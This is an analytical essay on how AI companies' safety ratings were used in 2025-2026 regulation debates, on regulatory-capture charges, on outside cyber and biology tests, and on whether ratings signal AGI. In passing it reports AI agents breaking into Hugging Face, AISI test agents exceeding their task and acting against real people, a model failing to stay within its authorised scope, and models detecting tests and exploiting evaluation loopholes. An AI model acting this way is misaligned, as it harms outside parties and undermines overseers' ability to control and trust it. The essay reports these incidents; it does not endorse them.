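The June order treated America's allies the same way as its rivals. Anthropic had already been blocking foreign adversaries from its most advanced models, so the order's main new effect abroad was on friendly countries. Axios reported that allied governments and companies lost tools they had been using to defend their networks. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and British customers lost access to the model three days after it launched.

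Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). He pointed to his government's investment of £1.1 billion in AI chips. Narayan was worried about dependence on a foreign supplier, and his argument doesn't depend on Fable being dangerous or AGI being near. Chips alone would not replace Fable, since Britain would also need a company able to train a model of that quality.

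Foreign organizations also waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored access only for a group of American organizations and was still working with the US government to extend it to its international partners. Their access depended on those talks, not on Anthropic's published safety rating.

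## How did developers and campaign groups use designations to argue for rules?

The companies that assign safety tiers seldom mentioned those tiers when they asked for rules. Between 2025 and late 2026, Anthropic moved from supporting a disclosure law to asking for mandatory tests, and OpenAI moved from warning about a patchwork of state rules to asking for binding national ones. Both based their arguments mainly on what their newest models could do, the growing use of AI in AI research, and the breach of Hugging Face.

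The clearest appeals to designations came from outside the AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, used Anthropic's ASL-3 designation to argue that voluntary promises are fragile. Three state legislators mentioned OpenAI's Critical rating when they asked the companies to slow down together.

### Two positions on state law in 2025

Less than four weeks after its first High designation, for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI (2025) published a letter to Governor Newsom warning that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". It asked California to bring state rules into line with national and emerging global standards, and invited him to imagine California's industries facing state-by-state limits on transistors during the Space Race. The designation commits a company only to its own safeguards, and a company can evidently suspect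 that its model gives novices real help with biological weapons and still argue against separate state rules.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the bill passed. It preferred a federal law, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic gave no measurements to support this claim about the pace of progress, and it mentioned neither AGI nor ASL-3, the safety tier it had activated in May.

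Anthropic described its published safety policy and system cards, pointed to similar practices at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and wrote that the California bill would "formalize" what these companies already did. It argued that these practices should be compulsory because competition might otherwise give companies with increasingly powerful models growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". It also wanted California to later require more detail about tests and let regulators update the rules.

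### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the worst risks. Disclosure was meant to produce the evidence for better laws. He thought that evidence had arrived, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. He wrote that the model had removed any doubt about the strategic importance of AI, for individual nations and for the world.

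Amodei based this danger claim on the model's hacking ability and didn't cite a safety tier. He also wrote that biological dangers "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. The evidence from Mythos supports only the cybersecurity claim, and he worded the other two as forecasts.

In the same essay, Amodei made a claim close to the AGI claim, but with different evidence. He cited scaling laws, which are observed regularities in how models improve as developers use more computing power. He wrote that if these continued for another year or two, the likely result would be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He added that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This evidence is more relevant to AGI than a rating for hacking, because it concerns general improvement.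 But scaling laws in the strict sense describe how well a model predicts data such as text, and the step from there to genius is Amodei's own judgement.

He wanted the government to treat the most powerful models like aircraft, with outside tests and the power to block or reverse a release. The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

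"Self-assessment is not enough", Anthropic wrote. An independent evaluator would also examine the models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's account of the risks. In one version of the scheme, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases in four situations:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
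- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The developers' tiers play almost no part in this scheme. A company would have to publish a new system card whenever it gave general access to a model materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the four areas, whatever tier it had assigned. Reaching a threshold would not count as a reportable incident. Anthropic's list of such incidents has the same four parts as the list in the final SB 53, from which legislators had removed the first crossing of a threshold. OpenAI would not have had to notify the government solely because it found that Astra met the Critical level.

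Anthropic admitted that a mature field of independent evaluators did not yet exist and that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate them and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The proposal went far beyond Trump's order of the same month, which made early government access voluntary and which many Democrats considered insufficient, Quartz reported.

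### OpenAI's call for "capability-based" regulation

OpenAI's position changed over the summer of 2026. On 3 June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on what the state safety laws had in common, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the main institution. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", according to Fortune (2026). It wanted companies whose models broke into another organization's systems during development or testing, as had happened with Hugging Face, to notify that organization.

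*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, is OpenAI's fullest case for rules. In it, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned.

Lehane's post came eight days after OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, but he did not mention the rating. He cited "Astra's capabilities", early signs that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and concluded that "AI is advancing quickly, and policy needs to move with it", which is the progress claim. He wrote that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days, but that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

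He also announced support for four California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse, and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". The cybersecurity ratings would have been good evidence for that jump, because they rose on the same scale from a precautionary High in February to a finding of Critical in September.

A "capability-based" law would turn something like OpenAI's tiers into legal categories, with a company's duties growing with what its models can do. Lawmakers would then need thresholds that people outside the company can apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected in its comments on the June blueprint that there are no agreed ways to evaluate self-improvement, loss of control, or even hacking and weapons ability. OpenAI's answer was to have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies whose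 models would be tested.

The institute also pointed out that the blueprint left "severe risk" undefined, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. It compared this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, under which officials have still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. OpenAI's omission is surprising because its own Preparedness Framework defines severe harm fairly precisely, by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage.

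OpenAI objected to the AI language in the Massachusetts bill and suggested annual outside audits like those in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. It later backed a federal measure that would require third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

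In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He accepted that it had hurt nobody and cost little, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

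Neither reason relies on a safety tier. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability". A reader could mistake this for a reference to OpenAI's scale, but he can't have meant its Critical level in cybersecurity, because Astra had already met it.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of others. Because laws take time, Amodei wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislators worked, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Altman also said that OpenAI would slow down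 without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026).

By late November Amodei was asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the industry as a whole. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Ratings for weapons or hacking could support only a small part of this broad claim about progress towards AGI.

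### What the campaign groups cited

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed three sponsors for SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In public, the sponsors relied more on AI companies' promises than on the companies' safety designations. Encode wrote in a press release that the bill "codifies voluntary commitments previously made by the largest AI developers" and would put all of them on the same footing. Senator Scott Wiener's office did the same in its own release, which went directly from the "capability jumps" to the commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made.

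The argument that legislators should hold companies to their own promises was a good one for getting a bill passed, because it didn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous the models were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

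Five days before Newsom signed SB 53, Encode AI (2025) and allies including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction sent a letter supporting the bill. They wrote that it contained "the basic protections that we failed to enact" when social media was new. The comparison is a reason to regulate a technology early, but it is not evidence that any particular AI danger is near.

The Center for AI Safety did name a tier when its AI Safety Newsletter reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security rules shortly before activating them. The rules no longer required protection against theft of the model's weights by employees who already had access to the systems that process them. The newsletter concluded that "voluntary governance is fragile", because nothing prevents a company from withdrawing a promise under competitive pressure. It used the designation to judge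 Anthropic's reliability, and the point would stand even if Claude Opus 4 were harmless.

They also criticized Anthropic for removing an earlier requirement from its policy in October 2024. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article by a freelance journalist, similarly charged that the company had released the model without meeting requirements it had once promised to meet. On the forum LessWrong, where Obsolete posted a copy of the article, someone writing from Anthropic's side called this false. They said that the policy specified thresholds for the next tier, ASL-4, and that the company had tested the model against them. The reply shows that Anthropic had defined the next tier by the time of the release. It doesn't address the more general complaint that the company could delete a requirement before it had to meet it.

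In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety called Claude Fable 5 significantly more capable than earlier models. It cited the model's score of 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of broad knowledge made up of very difficult academic questions, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. ControlAI, a group that lobbies British parliamentarians, campaigns directly on superintelligence and the risk of human extinction.

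The clearest use of a Critical rating came from the lawmakers behind three state safety laws: Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois. In September 2026 they called on the leading companies to agree to slow down until safety research caught up, with independent checks. In the announcement, Wiener's office described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach its "critical" cybersecurity threshold. That description is accurate and names the risk area, which people often leave out when they repeat a rating. But the legislators were mostly alarmed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face, whose behavior they called a "warning shot". The rating supported the claims about danger and, because it was OpenAI's first, about progress, but the legislators did not present it as a sign of AGI.

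### One designation, two lessons

A campaigner who cites a designation to argue for a law also has to show that companies will stop taking precautions voluntarily when doing so becomes expensive, or that some will never start. Otherwise, an opponent of regulation can cite the ASL-3 announcement as proof that voluntary policies work, since Anthropic tested its model, couldn't rule out a danger, added safeguards and told the public, although no law required any of it.

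The companies cite their own safety decisions to argue for regulation. In a post asking for binding rules, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop unsafe work "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". In late November the leaders of both companies again pointed to their decisions to hold back models when they called for tighter rules, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). President Trump, who favors "self-policing", could cite the same decisions as a reason not to regulate the companies.

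Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite is a serious problem for his side of the argument. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Five months earlier, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had warned that competition could push companies to loosen their safety commitments in this way.

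The ASL-3 activation had never tested that pledge, because the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were ready and Anthropic could keep its promise and release the model on the same day. The designation is good evidence that a company will add filters and security controls when they don't prevent a release, but little evidence of whether it would stop and let a rival move ahead. Anthropic withdrew the promise that covered that case.

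Amodei wrote in June that if Anthropic fixed a rigid list of requirements in advance, those that mattered little could take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks might not be on the list. The company had also found its thresholds more ambiguous than expected. These are good reasons to rewrite tests and thresholds, but they don't explain why a pause should depend on how far behind a competitor is.

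The best evidence for self-regulation came later that year, when Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No law required the delay, and Anthropic had already dropped its pledge, so competitive pressure doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. But nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay, and Anthropic alone decides how long the next one lasts. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

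A disclosure law like SB 53 wouldn't have preserved the pledge either, because it lets a company rewrite its policy as long as the company publishes its reasons. Thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, so a promise in one may not appear in the other. The February change is therefore an argument for duties that a company can't rewrite, like the outside evaluations in Anthropic's June proposal. Such duties could become as rigid as Amodei feared. The proposal is meant to reduce that risk by having an agency review at least once a year which developers the law should cover.

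## Could outsiders trust the designations?

By the end of 2026, outsiders had good reason to accept OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the same models and its results fit the rating. The biological designations were harder to confirm. The largest public laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found at most a modest average gain for beginners. The critics with the most political influence seldom raised either point and instead argued that the companies were profiting from fear.

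### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules, or influence the officials who enforce them, to their own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier.

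Sacks's post was a reply to Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks was therefore attacking the company's general tone and lobbying, not a particular safety tier.

He had addressed the evidence more directly in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, quotes him from a podcast that month. He accused Dario Amodei of presenting "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", citing Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as one example. He accepted that people could reasonably worry about AI, but said the company was hyping the worries "to a level that there's simply no evidence for".

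The objection that a warning overstates its evidence is better than the one about lobbying, because anyone can check a warning against the evidence for it. It applies poorly to the ASL-3 announcement, in which Anthropic said it did not know whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, but much better to people who repeated the announcement as proof that the model could help build a weapon.

Clark called the October attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. A week after the post, Amodei published a longer answer. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year, an exemption Anthropic had supported and had proposed in an early form. He added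 that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also said that Anthropic had given up substantial revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

The exemption is a good answer to the concern about startups, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic wanted to burden its larger rivals. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative site, argues that audits are a fixed cost that big companies absorb easily, and that Meta has the most to lose among competitors. But by the article's own figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in a year while Anthropic and OpenAI were losing billions, so Meta could pay for an audit more easily than either.

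The argument is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After a bad test, a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw it, but it can't recall files that people have already copied. Mandatory testing would therefore burden open-weight developers more, even if the same rule applied to everyone. Amodei denied wanting to ban such models and said that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" should face mandatory safety tests, according to Capital Brief.

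Anthropic's record on legislation doesn't fit the simplest charge, that it wants rules heavy enough to crush its competitors. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, recalls that the company opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. The record is consistent with a milder form of self-interest, in which Anthropic favors rules it already follows. Advocates of strict rules have made that complaint too. In October 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the federal bill that Anthropic had drafted unacceptable, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

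### What a high rating costs

Companies that exaggerated danger to win favorable rules would have to accept some losses. OpenAI delayed Astra after its August notice about the Critical threshold. Around the same time, security professionals were complaining that the leading models refused too many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set it to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that looked risky, so it will turn away some defenders who pay for the service.

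Axios's coverage also shows how quickly a precaution can be reported as fact. Three days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, Axios wrote that Astra had "reached" critical hacking abilities. OpenAI did not claim that until September.

The losses were limited, however. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the notice. It also turned the restrictions into a product by offering vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but kept selling other models, and its warnings evidently didn't frighten investors. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion article that repeats the charge of self-interest.

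The safety decision that looked most expensive had little to do with a model's capability tier. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. That was a problem with the model's behavior, whereas OpenAI's ratings measure capability. Seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its Critical rating in cybersecurity, so a Critical rating evidently doesn't keep a model off the market once OpenAI is satisfied with the safeguards. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety, but it doesn't show that the company's designations are sincere.

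A company that calls its model dangerous also risks having officials take the claim literally, as Anthropic found in the dispute over Fable 5. A company inventing dangers for commercial reasons would have to weigh that risk.

Sacks later explained the companies' caution differently. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, he told them to "go ahead" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission. He also wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and that after the Hugging Face breach it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability.

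This is a reasonable warning against treating every precaution as a sacrifice. But it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view in 2025 that the fears went beyond the evidence, because a company has no liability to worry about unless its model could help cause a damaging attack. Sacks also conceded, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Knowing a company's motives doesn't give outsiders that information, which is why their own tests are so important.

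### Companies that grade themselves

Developers write the thresholds, run the tests and decide the result. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every other company would have scored 54%.

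All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds used words like "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues note that they scored documents, so a company may do more or less in practice than its policy promises. One of them, Siméon Campos, had also helped write the standard they used. Even so, the low scores on thresholds suggest that a tier's name gives legislators little information unless the company also publishes the evidence behind it.

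Companies that grade their own models could rate the danger too low as easily as too high, since a lower rating gets a product to market sooner and with fewer restrictions. Testing can also miss things. The California report had raised the problem that models notice when they are being tested, and models also increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Self-grading is a reason to want outside checks, but it gives no particular reason to think that the companies are overstating the danger.

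### The British tests

AISI, a government body that often gets access to models before their release, provided the most thorough outside checks on hacking. It builds imitation company networks and has models attack them. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to attack, from scouting the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

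Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of the same model a few weeks later. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that version completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete. With ten attempts each, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, but the result on the second network also suggests that the model improved.

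| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, industrial systems | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
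| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

These results bear on a popular argument that Anthropic oversold Mythos. According to the research organization Epoch AI, skeptics argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. AISI did find the two models at a similar level, but that shows only that a second company had caught up. A few quiet months after the launch don't prove much either, because GPT-5.5's public users had to get past its safeguards and AISI's testers didn't. The skeptics are right that Anthropic's lead was short.

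The networks in the spring 2026 tests had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network belongs to a fictional research company, and its builders left no deliberate way in. The models received only an objective, to obtain a credential for an administrator's account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened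 cyber range* (2026). The models devised experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

This closely matches OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI had rated Sol High and both Astra models Critical. One way a model can meet the Critical threshold is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, said the models' behavior supported OpenAI's own rating.

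Whether Zero Energy counts as a "hardened target" is debatable. It had automated defenses but no security staff, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work in the simulation. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login credentials, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models, which might do better with a larger budget or human guidance, but it doesn't show that a real company with an alert security team would be as easy to breach.

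Results from Irregular, a private firm, are similar. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, but still none of the hardest.

The outside checks also had weaknesses. Sacks objected that METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's article on capture supports the general suspicion by tracing money from Anthropic's early investors to groups that campaign on AI safety, but METR is not among its examples. The criticism doesn't apply to AISI, which is part of the British government and has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

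In August 2026, however, AISI disclosed that some of its own agents had gone beyond their task during a hacking test and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September. The pause was therefore in force when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and the public confirmation came three months later.

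### A laboratory trial with beginners

AISI's attack simulations have no bearing on ASL-3, which was about weapons. The best public evidence on the weapons question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

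The main measure was whether a person finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

People with AI did better at some of the intermediate work. They succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), did so about six days sooner, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

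The trial is evidence against treating high scores on biology tests as proof of danger. The California report had cited o3 outperforming expert virologists, and Hong and colleagues gave their participants o3 along with models of similar strength. Specialists surveyed beforehand expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, so they overestimated both the beginners' ability and how much AI would help. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

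The trial doesn't refute Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4, even though it included that model. Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The trial doesn't rule that out either, because its result is compatible with AI more than doubling someone's chance of success. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial like this would miss a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. Anthropic also had to decide on the designation in May 2025, before the trial began.

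The trial also measured the average participant, while a company worried about a weapon has to consider the most capable and determined user. Hong and colleagues write that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole project. The study didn't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

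The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026, because the newest systems in it, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in its last weeks. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held the participants back, and people are getting better at using them. The trial also tested beginners, while Anthropic's June 2026 statement was that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

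One of the study's senior authors also worked at METR, and the study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. If the charge of fear-mongering were true of these people, they would have had little reason to publish a result this modest.

### Which objections policymakers heard

Policymakers heard the objection about motive most often because some of them raised it themselves, including Sacks, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Senator Josh Hawley. People who shared the suspicion drew opposite conclusions from it. Sacks wanted to leave the companies to slow down by themselves. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), published in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic, Noah called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution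 to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The complaint that developers grade themselves had more influence on policy. California's legislators debated audits but dropped them, and the White House accord of September 2026 included outside evaluators. On 18 September Townhall urged someone "in a hearing room" to ask who hires those evaluators. On 30 September METR's president testified to Hawley's subcommittee, and the press reported what he told senators about Hugging Face.

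British officials acted directly on outside tests. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organizations to reconsider their risks. He cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Help Net Security. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said the day before the result came out that the world had reached a "tipping point" because models were advancing much faster than anyone expected.

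Policymakers heard least about how weak the evidence of uplift was. In Sacramento in 2025, the Chamber of Progress objected to "hypothetical scenarios", but it had no trial to cite. Ministers received an accurate account of the precautionary designations in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues reported that companies had added safeguards because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. In a foreword to that report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that methods for managing AI risks were immature and had "significant evidence gaps". Hong and colleagues published their trial the same month, after California had passed its law. By September, when Congress was busiest with AI, members were mainly concerned with hacking, and the trial played no visible part in their debate.

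## Does a designation for weapons or hacking risk show that AGI is near?

A high rating for weapons or hacking is weak evidence that AGI is near. It has some value, because a model that can spend hours breaking into a network needs skills that AGI would also need. But the conclusion depends on assumptions that speakers seldom state when they mention safety ratings and AGI together. Written out, the argument goes like this:

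1. Developers raise a rating because a model has become more capable.
2. The new capability is general, so the model has also become better at most other cognitive work.
3. Models are crossing the developers' thresholds quickly.
4. Therefore AGI is near.

Concluding that AGI is near also requires an estimate of how much models still have to learn, which the argument leaves out. If they have a lot left to learn, AGI could be decades away even if progress is fast.

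### Why ratings rise

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra reflects greater ability, as AISI's later tests confirmed. Precautionary designations are harder to interpret, because a company may make one when its model has improved or when it no longer trusts the tests that used to reassure it.

A developer can assess a model more cautiously because of greater uncertainty, even if the model is no more capable. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed part of its assessment to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in hacking evaluations.

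### Is hacking a general skill?

The argument is appealing partly because "general" has two meanings. The models that developers rate are all general-purpose models. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered only such models, which the California Legislature's analysis defines as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A general-purpose model only has to be usable for many tasks, whereas AGI has to match people at nearly all tasks.

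Hacking skill is still connected to general ability. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that leading models struggled to recover from basic errors in long tasks. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into AISI's hardened network in runs of about fifteen hours, which it could hardly have done without recovering from mistakes. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills were unintended, according to OODA Loop's *Mythos AI may be a cybersecurity threat*. If such skills are a by-product of general improvement, a hacking rating partly measures that improvement.

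Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to security in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester. This is much better evidence of general ability than the Critical rating, though the gap between the two scores shows how much the result depends on the setup.

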